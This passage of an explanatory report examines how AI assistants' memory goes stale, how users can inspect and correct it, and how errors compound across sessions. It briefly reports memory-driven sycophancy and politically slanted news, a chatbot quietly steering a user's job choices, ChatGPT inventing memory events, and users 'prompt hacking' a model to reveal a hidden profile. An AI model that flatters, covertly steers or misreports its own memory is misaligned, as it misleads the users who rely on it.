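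An outdated entry likely stays in use because the newer entry doesn't explicitly contradict it. For example, "User lives in Seattle" and "User is setting up utilities in Portland" could both be true of someone with two homes. To conclude that the user has moved, a system has to infer from the second entry that the first is outdated, and a check for conflicting statements may not include that step.

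LightMem therefore kept both entries, and retrieval favoured the old one. A question about Seattle, for example, resembles an old entry about Seattle more than a new one about utilities in another city. For direct questions about the old state, the 20 retrieved entries included the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence in only 5.2%.

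Even with the new evidence in the prompt, the model failed 56.1% of the direct questions, 99.0% of those that assumed the old state, and 78.6% of the unprompted ones. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed most of these errors.

In one scenario, a user living in Seattle later moves to Austin. When asked directly, LightMem's model answered that the user had moved to Austin. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it gave Seattle advice. For that question, the Seattle entry ranked first and the highest-ranked entry about Austin was tenth.

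In another example, a user who normally sees friends twice a week starts working night shifts and has only one free evening a week. When asked whether the user could commit to regular sessions on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, the model correctly advised against it. But when a request assumed two evenings with friends, the model did not correct the assumption, even though it had the same stored entries and mentioned the night shifts in its answer.

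### Deciding what still holds when a remark arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision when it stores new information. It uses labelled slots, such as the user's current home, current commute and lasting preferences. The slot for current home normally holds one value, so a new home should normally replace the old one. The slot for lasting preferences can hold several, so a new hobby should not replace an earlier one.

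When the user mentions the broken leg, CUPMEM first records the change in the health slot. It then collects older entries that the change might affect. It looks in the slots that the change directly involves and in others that common sense suggests it could affect, and it also runs a limited search of the whole memory. An injury can affect transport, so CUPMEM collects the entry about the cycling commute even though the user didn't mention it.

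A language model then decides whether each of these entries still holds, has gone out of date, needs replacing, or has become unsafe to rely on without a known replacement. The user with the broken leg probably isn't cycling to work but may be taking a bus or working from home, so CUPMEM can mark the current commute as unknown. It keeps outdated entries as history rather than deleting them. When a question arrives, CUPMEM checks whether the question relies on outdated information and bases the answer on the entries that still hold.

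CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall with GPT-4o-mini as its base model, while GPT-4o-mini reading the history by itself scored 8.7%. On Type I conflicts, CUPMEM correctly answered 91% of the direct questions and 78% of those that assumed the old state. It did almost as well on Type II conflicts, where the change affected a different attribute, scoring 89% and 75%.

CUPMEM did much worse at adapting its behaviour unprompted, scoring 32% on Type I and 43% on Type II. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 71% and 55% with no memory system. When a question assumes that the user cycles daily, CUPMEM can check that assumption against its memory. A request for a commute plan contains no such assumption, so the system has to work out that the user's health matters to the answer, and the model then has to use that information in its plan.

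CUPMEM depends on a fixed list of slots, such as the user's current commute. Chao and colleagues say they drew up the list without using the benchmark's scenarios, but a change that fits none of the slots would be harder to handle. Each scenario also contains only one change, whereas real users change several things at once or change gradually.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper by other researchers, reran CUPMEM with a Qwen model on 20 of the Type II scenarios. CUPMEM scored about 86% on the 19 that returned an answer, or about 82% if the other one counts as a failure. This supports the claim that CUPMEM can detect indirect changes, though 20 scenarios are too few for a precise estimate.

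How well a language model decides which entries still hold depends on the system's design. In *StaleBench*, a model that judged in a single step whether two entries were about the same fact did worse than every mechanical rule in the comparison. A system built for such decisions did rather well, even with a smaller model.

### Why newer models still build on old facts

In August 2026, Sun and He ran all 400 STALE scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, which answered from excerpts retrieved by a search. It scored 39.5% overall. On Type I conflicts, it got 61.5% of the direct questions right, 21.5% of those that assumed the old state, and 63.5% of the unprompted ones. On Type II conflicts, the corresponding scores were 29.0%, 12.5% and 49.0%.

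This doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini had the full history and Claude had only about 5,700 tokens of excerpts, which contained both the old and the new evidence in only 58% of cases. But reading only excerpts is closer to how most memory products work. Claude's accuracy was about two-thirds lower on Type I questions worded as if the old state still held than on direct ones, as was Gemini's.

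Sun and He also investigated why unprompted questions cause trouble even after the system has recorded the change. One safeguard is to have another model read the draft answer, list the draft's assumptions about the user, and check them against memory. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method caught the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all answers to questions that assumed the old state, but in only 38% of answers to unprompted questions. Giving the checker examples, or asking it to reason step by step, reduced that last figure to 13%.

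The method fails because an answer can depend on a fact without stating it. If an assistant suggests a weekend at places around Seattle, the draft doesn't have to include the sentence "You live in Seattle", so the checker may find no claim to compare with memory. Sun and He define an answer as dependent on a fact about the user if its content would have to change when that fact changed, so the weekend plan depends on where the user lives even if the answer doesn't mention it.

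They therefore reversed the check with a system that lists what has changed about the user, tests the draft against each change, and rewrites it if it relies on an old value. This raised the overall score from 39.5% to 73.6%, and the unprompted scores to 80.5% on Type I and 75.5% on Type II. GPT-5.5 both rewrote the drafts and judged the results, which could bias the scores upward, but a Gemini judge gave nearly the same overall score. On a separate, harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not improve accuracy.

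### A rule that no remark contradicted

All these methods rely on the user saying something that conflicts with the old entry. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes a case in which he had no reason to say anything like that. He had told his AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and white papers from AI companies. For months, the tool left these out because of one line near the top of his memory file.

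The only symptom was that papers were missing. Colleagues kept emailing him work that the tool should have found, but he took this as a sign that he was well connected, and only later thought to read the file.

The entry recorded his words correctly, and he never said anything to contradict it. He still wanted good research months after he wrote the rule, but the rule no longer served that purpose because his field had changed. A system like CUPMEM would have had no new remark to detect this from.

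His story is a single case, and he wrote the rule himself, but an assistant's own entries can hide results in the same way. If "User is vegetarian" keeps fish out of every list of suggestions, a user who now eats fish still sees good meals. A missing suggestion is harder to notice than an unwanted one because nothing on the screen needs correcting. This makes preferences that exclude things especially likely to stay in use after they are out of date.

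### Dropping a preference that still holds

A system that looks harder for outdated entries will also mark some as outdated that are still true. The user with the broken leg may be cycling again by spring, but a system that has marked the cycling commute as outdated may keep suggesting taxis. Chao and colleagues accounted for this in STALE by setting the date of each question so that the new state would still apply, but a real user might ask at any time.

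STALE can't measure whether a system wrongly doubts preferences that still hold, because every scenario contains a real change. A system that doubted every old memory would pass all the direct questions, since it only has to recognize that the old information may no longer hold. In practice, the same system would keep asking a lifelong vegetarian whether she still avoids meat.

When Sun and He used GPT-4o-mini as the checker, its corrections reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations from 60.0% to 43.3%. With stronger models, an earlier version of their system caught 97.5% of real changes but treated 5% to 58% of still-valid information as outdated, depending on the kind of case. The final version reduced these false alarms to between 0% and 5% but caught only 87.5% of real changes.

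Deleting entries by age is a poor solution because it can discard many preferences that still hold. Suppose that 2% of the preferences that still hold become outdated each month. After two years, about 62% (0.98²⁴) would still be true. Keeping all the two-year-old entries would leave 38 of every 100 wrong, but deleting them all would also discard the 62 that were right.

Asking the user can settle doubtful cases, but models don't seem to ask at the right times. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests models on conflicts that they can't resolve from memory alone, and they were weakest at asking for clarification. Sun and He's system asked too often. Three judging models rated between 56% and 94% of the questions it added to its answers as unnecessary.

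Wrongly dropping an entry can also be dangerous. A user with a peanut allergy might ask for a satay recipe to serve to friends. If the system then deletes her allergy entry as outdated, the next recipe it suggests for her could contain peanuts.

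## Can users see and correct what is remembered?

When an assistant deletes the record of a peanut allergy the user still has, or keeps the record of a diet she has given up, she is often the only person who knows its memory is wrong. The companies leave much of the correction to her and tell her she can do it. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory. Google uses the same phrase to promote Gemini's Personal Intelligence, and Microsoft tells Copilot users that they are "always in control" of their data. A user has that control only if she can find the error and her correction lasts.

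### What an assistant stores, displays and uses

Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT what to cook for her father, who can't stand spicy food, and ChatGPT stored the dislike as hers. The page that shows her what ChatGPT remembers might leave out this entry and list only two true ones, that she lives in Leeds and that she cooks in bulk on Sundays. When she asks for a dinner idea, ChatGPT suggests a mild korma because of the missing entry, and she can't find the mistake by reading the page.

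OpenAI warns users that the memory summary is a high-level view and may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. If the system treats the user's dislike of spicy food as a minor detail, the summary may omit it, even though it affects her dinner every week.

Even if she knew everything in memory, she still wouldn't know which parts affected a given answer. ChatGPT may show some of these below a response, in a list called Sources, which can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email. Below the korma answer, it might link to the chat about her father. She could then see what caused the mistake, and either delete the chat or mark it as not relevant.

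But OpenAI says that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. If the list doesn't mention spicy food, a memory about it may still have shaped her dinner plan. ChatGPT also leaves the list out when a user shares a conversation by link, so a friend who opens the plan won't see what it was based on.

Memory can affect an answer before ChatGPT starts to write it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use details such as location or dietary preferences to write a better web search query. If the false entry turns a search for restaurants into one for restaurants with mild food, the Sichuan place around the corner may never appear in the results, and she could get a worse answer even if ChatGPT summarizes those results perfectly.

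Some effects are hard to trace to any one entry. CJR describes research at MIT and Penn State that used 38 people's interactions to compare several models with memory on and off. Memory made the models more sycophantic, and they sometimes presented news in a way that matched the user's politics. A user's politics might show in the tone of a hundred chats, which a list of sources can't easily convey. Users may not look for the cause, because they often like the result. CJR also cites a paper in Science in which participants rated sycophantic responses as higher quality.

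Memory can also influence advice without the user noticing. The Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times gives the example of a user who mentions money worries in passing. Weeks later, the chatbot steers her towards better-paid jobs instead of ones that might suit her more, and doesn't tell her why. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, keeps memory turned off on his own accounts. He told the newspaper that it definitely affects results but that nobody really knows how much.

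### The profile that users had to extract

In spring 2025, ChatGPT users could open the list of saved memories in their settings, but not the new profile that ChatGPT had built from their past chats. Rehberger reported on Embrace The Red that users could neither change this profile nor read it without "prompt hacking", such as asking the model to print it.

Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, objected mainly to the loss of control. He argued that the skill of prompting a model is choosing the text it sees. With ChatGPT's older memory feature, he could read its notes at any time and delete the ones that didn't help, but the new one added a long description of him to every chat, and he had no say in what it contained.

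The profile also spoiled one of his experiments. He gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood and asked it to guess the location, then realized that it could tell from earlier chats that he lived in Half Moon Bay. He had to start again because, although the stored fact was correct, a right answer no longer showed that the model could work out the location from the photograph.

Many more people ask chatbots for a second opinion than run experiments on them, and they can have Willison's problem too. If a user has spent a month telling ChatGPT that her landlord is unreasonable, and then asks whether a new rent increase is fair, she can't tell whether ChatGPT is judging the increase or agreeing with what she said before.

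Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out, but it could not give him an answer. He worked out that he could turn the feature off, or archive a chat to stop it from influencing later ones. He wanted memory that stayed inside a project, which OpenAI added in August 2025. Archiving may no longer work as he described, since OpenAI now tells users to remove unwanted information from archived chats too.

Users can still ask ChatGPT what it remembers, and OpenAI suggests that they do. The reply can include details that the summary leaves out, but the model generates it like any other answer, so it can be wrong. When Rehberger used this method, he found that ChatGPT had made up some memory events. A user who gets a wrong answer may search for an entry that doesn't exist.

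### What Claude, Gemini and Copilot show

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude keeps everything it remembers in short files, listed by topic, which users can read, edit or delete. In Anthropic's example, a user replaces her company's old name in one file, and Claude uses the right name in every later conversation. If the files are complete, a user who reads them all will see every false entry, though she still has to recognize it as false.

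Anthropic says that Claude's searches of old chats also appear in the conversation as tool calls, which are records of the software the model used. Citations link to the original chats. In the spicy food example, the user could follow the link and see that she had been writing about her father. Anthropic describes these citations for past chats but not for topics, so a user might read every topic and still not know which one affected an answer.

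Gemini labels some of the answers that use its memory. Google says that "Your saved info" usually appears below a response that uses something the user saved, but that Gemini occasionally gets this label wrong. Users therefore can't fully trust either the label or its absence. For data from Gmail, Photos and other connected apps, Google says only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't.

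Woodward notes that Gemini users can regenerate a response without personalization, which also lets them test for the effect of memory. If Gemini suggests a korma with personalization and a vindaloo without it, memory may be the reason, but one pair of answers proves little because a model can give different answers to the same question anyway. If five personalized answers are all mild and five others include several hot dishes, that is much better evidence. This test works even when Gemini doesn't name its sources, but few people would repeat a request ten times.

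Microsoft's Copilot Chat shows a "Memory updated" notice when it saves something. A user who sees it right after asking about her father's dinner is well placed to notice a mistake, because she remembers what she meant. The notice helps less with errors that arise later, when Copilot merges the entry with others.

For the consumer Copilot app released in August 2026, Microsoft explains how to delete memories one at a time or all together, but not how to edit one. Microsoft told the Wall Street Journal that users can also update specific memories, so they may be able to do this by telling Copilot the correct version in a chat.

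### Removing one false preference from ChatGPT

The woman who likes spicy food may have to look in five places to remove the false entry from ChatGPT. These are the steps, based on OpenAI's instructions:

1. She opens the memory summary in her settings. If it mentions the dislike, she highlights the text and enters a correction.
2. If her account has a separate list of saved memories, she finds the entry there and edits or deletes it.
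3. She deletes the chat about her father's dinner, along with any other chats, including archived ones, that contain the same information.
4. She looks through the files in her ChatGPT library, where she may have a meal plan marked "no chilli", and deletes any that could cause the same mistake.
5. She checks connected apps. If Gmail contains a restaurant booking that asks for mild food, she has to delete the email or disconnect Gmail.

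OpenAI says that disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete earlier conversations that used its content. If ChatGPT read the booking and discussed it with her, she has to delete that chat too.

An illustrative calculation shows how easily she could miss something. If the information is in five places, and she has an independent 80% chance of dealing with each, the chance that she removes all of it is

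0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

So two times out of three, at least one copy remains. A remaining copy won't always do harm, since ChatGPT might interpret the chat about her father correctly the next time. But she gets no message saying whether she has found every copy.

Full removal also takes away things she wanted to keep. If she deletes the chat, she loses the recipes in it, and ChatGPT may lose the correct fact that her father dislikes spicy food. If she disconnects Gmail because of one booking, ChatGPT can no longer use any of her other emails.

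She could instead correct the entry by writing, "My father can't stand spicy food, but I love it." This keeps the fact about her father and gives the system a plain statement that contradicts the old inference. Correcting is probably the better choice when a memory is partly right. However, OpenAI's instructions don't explain how ChatGPT weighs a correction against an old chat that seems to contradict it.

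The summary also has a "Delete and turn off memory" option. It deletes everything remembered in the summary, including whatever was correct, but leaves the chats in place.

### Why a deleted entry can come back

When a user deletes a memory entry, the conversation the system inferred it from remains. The next time the system processes that conversation, it can produce the same entry again.

According to OpenAI, if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history. A background process that keeps rereading old chats could do the same even if the user changes no settings. This is probably why OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information.

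A false inference is especially likely to come back after the user deletes it. If the system misread "My father can't stand spicy food" in May, it will process the same words in September and may misread them again. A newer model might read them correctly, but deleting the entry doesn't by itself make a correct reading more likely.

Deleting only the chat can fail too, because the entry may survive. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, and Anthropic has moved towards the same arrangement. In Claude's legacy memory, the synthesized summary dropped the contents of a deleted conversation within 24 hours. In the current version, Anthropic says, the related entries stay until the user deletes them. If she deletes only the chat, she keeps the claim that she dislikes spicy food but loses the conversation that would show where it came from.

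The rules differ between products:

| Product | If the user deletes a chat | If the user turns memory off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Separate saved memories can remain | Information from past chats goes within 30 days of turning off "Reference chat history"; saved memories remain |
| Claude (current) | Topics remain | "Pause" keeps all memories; "Reset" permanently deletes them |
| Claude (legacy) | The summary drops its contents within 24 hours | "Pause" keeps all memories; "Reset" permanently deletes them |
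| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories remain; details from chat history go within seven days, once the user has deleted every chat that mentions them | Saved memories remain, unused; details from chat history go after 30 days |

The delays make it hard to check whether a deletion worked. OpenAI says deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through its systems but doesn't say how long. If ChatGPT suggests another korma the next morning, the user can't tell whether the deletion is still in progress, whether she missed a copy, or whether ChatGPT has made the same inference again. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, although it says ChatGPT won't use a deleted saved memory for personalization.

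Workplace rules for deleting old chats may not cover memories. An employer using Microsoft 365 Copilot can have chats deleted after three months, but Microsoft says that this policy doesn't apply to Copilot's memory. Copilot can therefore keep an old preference after the chat that explains it has been deleted.

Independent tests have also found deletion unreliable. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, examined chatbots' memory settings in July 2025. The systems sometimes deleted memories on request but at other times could bring deleted ones back. CJR doesn't report how often this happened or what caused it, and the companies have since changed their memory systems.

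### The divorce that kept coming up

Sometimes a user wants an assistant to know something but not to bring it up. Brian Del Rosario, the software engineer whose chatbot raised his diet on holiday, told the chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it wouldn't include her in a future trip. According to Hindustan Times, it then brought up the divorce in conversations about other subjects. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that he was stretching himself thin because of the divorce. When he complained about a bad day at work, it blamed the divorce for his stress.

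One user told a chatbot that he hadn't meant it to comment on his divorce at every chance, but it "wouldn't let go of it". The article reporting this doesn't name the chatbot or say whether he tried any controls beyond telling it to stop, so we can't tell which step failed.

He needed the chatbot to take the divorce into account when it worked out who was going on a trip, and to leave it out of conversations about work. Deleting the memory would not have achieved this. The memory was accurate, and without it the chatbot might have started planning trips for his wife again.

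ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" is closer to that. OpenAI says that it reduces future references to the information without deleting the original source, but does not say that it stops them. Even if ChatGPT never mentioned the divorce, it could keep recommending a lighter schedule because of it. That would annoy Del Rosario less, but he would find it harder to detect. OpenAI also says that users can tell ChatGPT not to use the information at all, but then ChatGPT might not use it for trips either.

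An assistant told not to mention someone has to keep some record of that person to follow the instruction. OpenAI, for example, treats "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference for ChatGPT to follow in later chats. If the user later tries to delete everything that mentions Stan, she may delete the instruction too, and one remaining chat about him could be enough for ChatGPT to bring him up.

Google told the Wall Street Journal that users can now block specific information from resurfacing without turning off personalization. It had already acknowledged the problem in January 2026, when Woodward warned that Gemini may struggle with changes in relationships, such as divorces. He asked users to give a thumbs-down when Gemini connected unrelated topics. This feedback may help Google improve the model, but Woodward doesn't say that it changes what Gemini remembers about the user.

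Del Rosario eventually began using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. This limits where each fact can appear, since a chatbot he uses for work can't mention a divorce he never told it about. But he has to do the sorting himself, and he loses some of the benefit he values in telling one chatbot everything. He said the chatbot was sometimes the only one that got the full picture of his mother's death, the divorce, his children and his job.

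### Do people use these controls?

There is little evidence on how ordinary users manage their assistants' memory. The Wall Street Journal says that many users don't know about the newer controls or never check them, but it gives no figures and cites no study. Users have little reason to look for an entry they never asked for, and in the ChatGPT accounts that Dash and colleagues studied, users had asked for very few of the entries.

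Most people who describe their own habits in public are experts, and several of them avoid the detailed controls. Joseph turned memory off entirely, as did Mike Taylor, the consultant whose chatbot sent him to a British-style bar. Taylor wants to know what is shaping the answers he gets. Willison disliked the profile but was reluctant to turn it off because he wanted to see what regular users see. These examples don't show what a typical user does, but they suggest that even people who understand the controls don't always think it worthwhile to correct entries one by one.

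A good study would have to measure more than awareness. Suppose 60% of users know about the memory page, half of those open it in a given year, and half of the people who open it find a particular error and fully remove it. Then

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 15%

of users with that error would repair it within the year, although a survey would report that most people know about the controls. Researchers could measure the last step by asking participants to remove a false entry from their own accounts, and then testing a week or a month later whether it still affected the answers. The delay matters because an entry can come back after the participant thinks it is gone.

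Users may find it harder to recognize an error than to find the page. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that a user can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact she stated herself, but that a wrong assumption the system made about her is the hardest kind of error to see. This is probably true of plausible assumptions. A user who eats spicy food every week would notice "User hates spicy food" at once, but she might overlook "User enjoys simple home cooking", even if it came from the same chat and also makes ChatGPT suggest bland dinners.

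### The case for a summary

The companies can fairly argue that the old list was too much work for users to maintain. In a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, OpenAI said that saved memories often became stale, that users had to update them by hand, and that entries could contradict each other. Someone with 200 entries would have to read them all to find a contradiction, and few people would do that. OpenAI says the new summary lets users quickly see the highlights, add or update information, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

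Users also have more control than they did in 2025, when they had to trick the model into showing them its profile. They can now read an overview, correct a passage, trace some answers to their sources, and ask ChatGPT to stop mentioning a subject. Where OpenAI offers the choice, they can switch back to the older list, which on some plans has search, sorting and a version history.

But a specific error is harder to find in a summary. An entry such as "User can't stand spicy food" contains one claim, which the user can judge true or false. A summary might describe her as someone who "often cooks for her family and favours mild, simple dishes", which is partly true, so it is harder to judge. The system also chooses the highlights by estimating what matters, and that estimate can be wrong in the same way as the memory.

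In the Tom's Guide piece, Amanda Caswell concludes that convenience and visibility conflict. She leaves the feature on anyway because it saves her from repeating herself, and she advises readers to check occasionally that the summary is right. Claude's design suggests that the two can be partly reconciled, since Claude also updates its memory without being asked, and Anthropic says that users can still read all of it. They may not want to after several years, when there may be hundreds of topics.

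### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over inaccurate data, whatever a settings page lets them change. Article 5 requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for their intended use. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed. Under Article 12, the organization normally has one month to tell them what it has done, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

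On a plain reading, these rules cover memory entries. "User can't stand spicy food" is a false statement about an identifiable person, and ChatGPT uses it to choose her meals. The articles do not limit these rights to data that a company displays. A user who suspects that the summary omits something can first request a copy of her data under Article 15. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories.

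The purpose also matters for stale memory. Once a user starts eating fish, "User was vegetarian in May" is still an accurate record of the past but no longer an accurate guide to her lunches. Because Article 5 applies whether or not anyone complains, a company arguably can't leave all the checking to its users. The same applies when a system keeps recreating an entry that the user has corrected, since the company then holds the false data again.

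Wrong entries can be about more serious matters than food. According to CJR, 28% of the entries in the study by Dash and colleagues contained information that the GDPR classes as sensitive, a category that includes health and religious beliefs.

No court or data-protection authority seems to have published a decision on a wrong entry in an assistant's memory, so it is unclear how much a company must do about one. In 2025 Rehberger guessed on Embrace The Red that ChatGPT's profile had not yet launched in Europe because users couldn't inspect it. Google does not offer the beta version of Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and doesn't give a reason on the product's page. Google's privacy information for Gemini covers how people can ask the company to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses, but correcting a response would not necessarily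 correct the memory entry behind it.

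## How do memory errors compound across sessions?

While a wrong entry stays in memory, the assistant uses it in new conversations, and the system can create further entries from those conversations. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of how language models compress and store information, describes a loop in which stored memories shape the model's answers. The system then writes those answers and the user's corrections back into memory, so the loop can either spread an error or repair it.

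Errors can build up in three ways. Old entries can influence the new ones the model writes. The system can treat the user's acceptance of its own suggestions as fresh evidence. And each time the system rewrites an entry, it may lose or change information. The third has the strongest experimental support, although most of those experiments tested agents that solve puzzles or household tasks, not assistants that record preferences.

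### Old entries as material for new ones

Suppose a user asked for a vegetarian recipe because a guest was coming, and the system stored "User is vegetarian". A month later, she asks how to get more iron in her diet. With the old entry in its prompt, the model might store "User wants plant-based sources of iron", although she never mentioned plants. If she then finds and deletes "User is vegetarian", the entry about iron remains and still suggests a vegetarian diet.

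In spring 2025, ChatGPT's software copied saved memories into the system prompt, so the model's input included the old entries when it wrote new ones. The old entries could therefore influence the new ones, but this design doesn't show how often they do.

The word-overlap figures from real accounts are weak evidence that memory errors compound. When Dash and colleagues added entries from past conversations to the comparison, the overlap rose from 70% to 84%. They suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones.

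The 14-point rise is weak evidence that old entries influence new ones, because it would probably occur even if the model wrote every entry without access to the old ones. Entries share stock words such as "user" and "prefers", and people keep talking about the same job and the same children. Adding the same number of entries from a stranger's account would show how much of the rise comes from stock words. To measure influence directly, researchers could run the same conversation with and without a false entry in memory and compare what the model stores.

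In the same study, GPT-4o rated how well supported each new entry was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.11 when it saw the current conversation and its entries, and 4.25 when it also saw entries from past conversations. So some entries looked better supported once earlier entries counted as evidence, which is reasonable if the earlier entries are true. But GPT-4o could also rate "User wants plant-based sources of iron" as well supported because of the false entry about her diet. The 77% of entries that it rated as stated or paraphrased may therefore include some errors carried over from earlier entries.

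An old entry can also influence a new one after the user has deleted it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They study agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step, and describe the process as a chain:

stored rule → behaviour → record of the behaviour → new rule

When an agent follows a wrong rule in its memory, the resulting behavior becomes part of the record of its sessions. A model that later draws lessons from that record may infer the same rule again, even if the rule has been deleted, because deleting it doesn't change the record.

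The same could happen to a user whose assistant wrongly records that she can't stand spicy food. For a month, it plans mild dinners for her. She then deletes the entry and the chat that caused it, but the dinner plans are still in her history, and a background process that reads them could conclude that she likes mild food.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that discard such rules after each task with agents that store them for reuse. The agents that discarded the rules succeeded more often in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of simulated household tasks when it discarded the rules and 26.7% when it stored them. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded on 96.0% of the same tasks when it discarded the rules and 92.7% when it stored them.

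This is good evidence that stored inferences can do harm, but it doesn't show that bad rules lead to more rules, because a bad rule harms an agent every time the agent retrieves it, even if it never produces another. Wang and colleagues' only evidence that rules produce other rules is associations between earlier rules and later ones. They also note that discarding the rules doesn't fully break the chain, because the records of past behaviour remain.

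Errors that begin when the system writes an entry have the most opportunity to spread, since every later session can reuse them. In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced wrong answers on LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations, to the earliest step that failed. When the model answered a question that the conversation gave too little evidence to answer, 97.7% of the errors began at writing, where unsupported or overgeneralized claims entered memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began at retrieval. Assigning each error to the earliest failed step tilts the count towards writing, but it is the right way to find errors that a system could reuse.

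### Counting the assistant's own effect as evidence

An assistant that acts on a guess about a user's preference changes what she does next, and may then treat her behaviour as confirmation of the guess. An illustrative calculation shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose one user in five always prefers quiet restaurants, so the odds that a given user has this standing preference are 1:4. A user asks for a quiet place for dinner. People with the standing preference are three times as likely as others to ask this, so the odds rise to

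1:4 × 3 = 3:4

which is a probability of 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. She may well have wanted a quiet place only that evening.

The system nevertheless stores "User prefers quiet restaurants". The next three times she asks for a restaurant, the assistant suggests only quiet ones, and each time she books one. If the system counts each booking as another sign worth a factor of 3, the odds become

3:4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81:4

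or 95%.

The bookings are much weaker evidence than that. Almost anyone who wants dinner and gets a list of quiet restaurants will book one. If people who prefer quiet restaurants accept the suggestion 95% of the time and everyone else accepts it 90% of the time, each booking multiplies the odds that the user has the preference by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Three bookings raise the probability from 43% to 47%.

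Suppose 700 users make the original request, of whom about 300 have the standing preference and 400 don't. At these acceptance rates, 257 of the 300 and 292 of the 400 accept all three suggestions. If a system assigns each of these 549 people a 95% probability of having the preference, it would be wrong about 26 of them if that probability were accurate, but it is wrong about 292.

The mistake is to treat the bookings as independent of the guess. If the assistant had offered both quiet and lively places each time and she had chosen a quiet one three times, a factor of 3 for each choice could be reasonable. The evidence a choice provides depends on the other options, which an entry such as "User booked a quiet restaurant" doesn't record.

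Assistants may not calculate odds this way, but a process that builds a profile from past chats would find one request for a quiet restaurant and three bookings at quiet restaurants, which looks like a consistent pattern. It could discount the bookings if it detected that the assistant had offered only quiet restaurants. Earlier tests suggest that models often lose this kind of information. When the models tested by Zhan and colleagues kept a claim that the user hadn't made, they dropped its source about two-thirds of the time.

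At least one memory product has begun to store more of what the assistant says. Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm* explains that the older system often ignored statements such as "I've booked your flight for March 3". The new one stores the assistant's confirmations and recommendations "with equal weight". This helps a user who later asks when her flight leaves. It could also help the system treat a restaurant booking as weaker evidence of her taste when the assistant suggested the restaurant, provided that the entry records who suggested it. Without that detail, the system treats the assistant's recommendation as further evidence of her taste.

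Some systems would also treat their own use of an entry as a reason to keep it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, adopt a formula from earlier work in which an entry's relevance, w, falls with the time since the system last successfully retrieved it:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ ÷ η)^κ)

Here Δτ is that time, η sets how fast relevance falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. Their framework removes or archives entries whose relevance drops too low. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, the relevance of an entry that the system retrieves every week never falls below 0.79, while that of an entry unused for 90 days falls to 0.05. If the assistant retrieves "User prefers quiet restaurants" every Friday, its relevance stays high whether or not the entry is true.

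The same feedback loop can form around opinions. Most models in PersistBench adjusted objective answers to match the user's stored beliefs. If the user agrees with such an answer, the system gets another apparent sign that she holds the belief.

The arithmetic holds for any system that counts acceptances this way, but how often assistants do so is an open question. The studies by Zhan and colleagues and by Pulipaka and colleagues each tested one part of the circle, but neither tested all of it, from the first guess to the entry that appears to confirm that guess.

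### What rewriting does to an entry

Each rewrite during consolidation can introduce an error. To find such errors, *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records everything a memory system does as a graph. Each point in the graph is either a piece of text, such as a user's message, a stored entry or a prompt, or an operation, such as extracting, updating or retrieving an entry. Lines connect each operation to the text it used and the text it produced, so a researcher can follow a fact from the original message to the wrong answer, even if the two are many sessions apart.

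The researchers then look for the earliest operation that was both faulty and decisive. An operation is decisive if the final answer would have been right had that operation and everything after it worked properly. For example, a system might store a preference correctly in March, overwrite it wrongly in May, and first give a bad answer in July. The May update is the fault to fix.

Deng and colleagues applied this to four systems, including Mem0, using public datasets of conversations written by language models. They built a test set of 160 failures from 1,514 errors, and team members traced these failures by hand. They also built a tracer that follows the graph automatically and used it to produce a report on Mem0.

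The report found that when Mem0 extracted facts, it tended to keep general information about the user and drop the finer details. The report also found updates that changed an entry's time but not its wording.

A wrong date can bring back an outdated preference. Suppose a system stores "User is vegetarian" in March and "User eats fish" in August. In September, an update gives the March entry a new date, although the user has said nothing more about her diet. If the system relies on the newest entry, it will treat her as vegetarian again.

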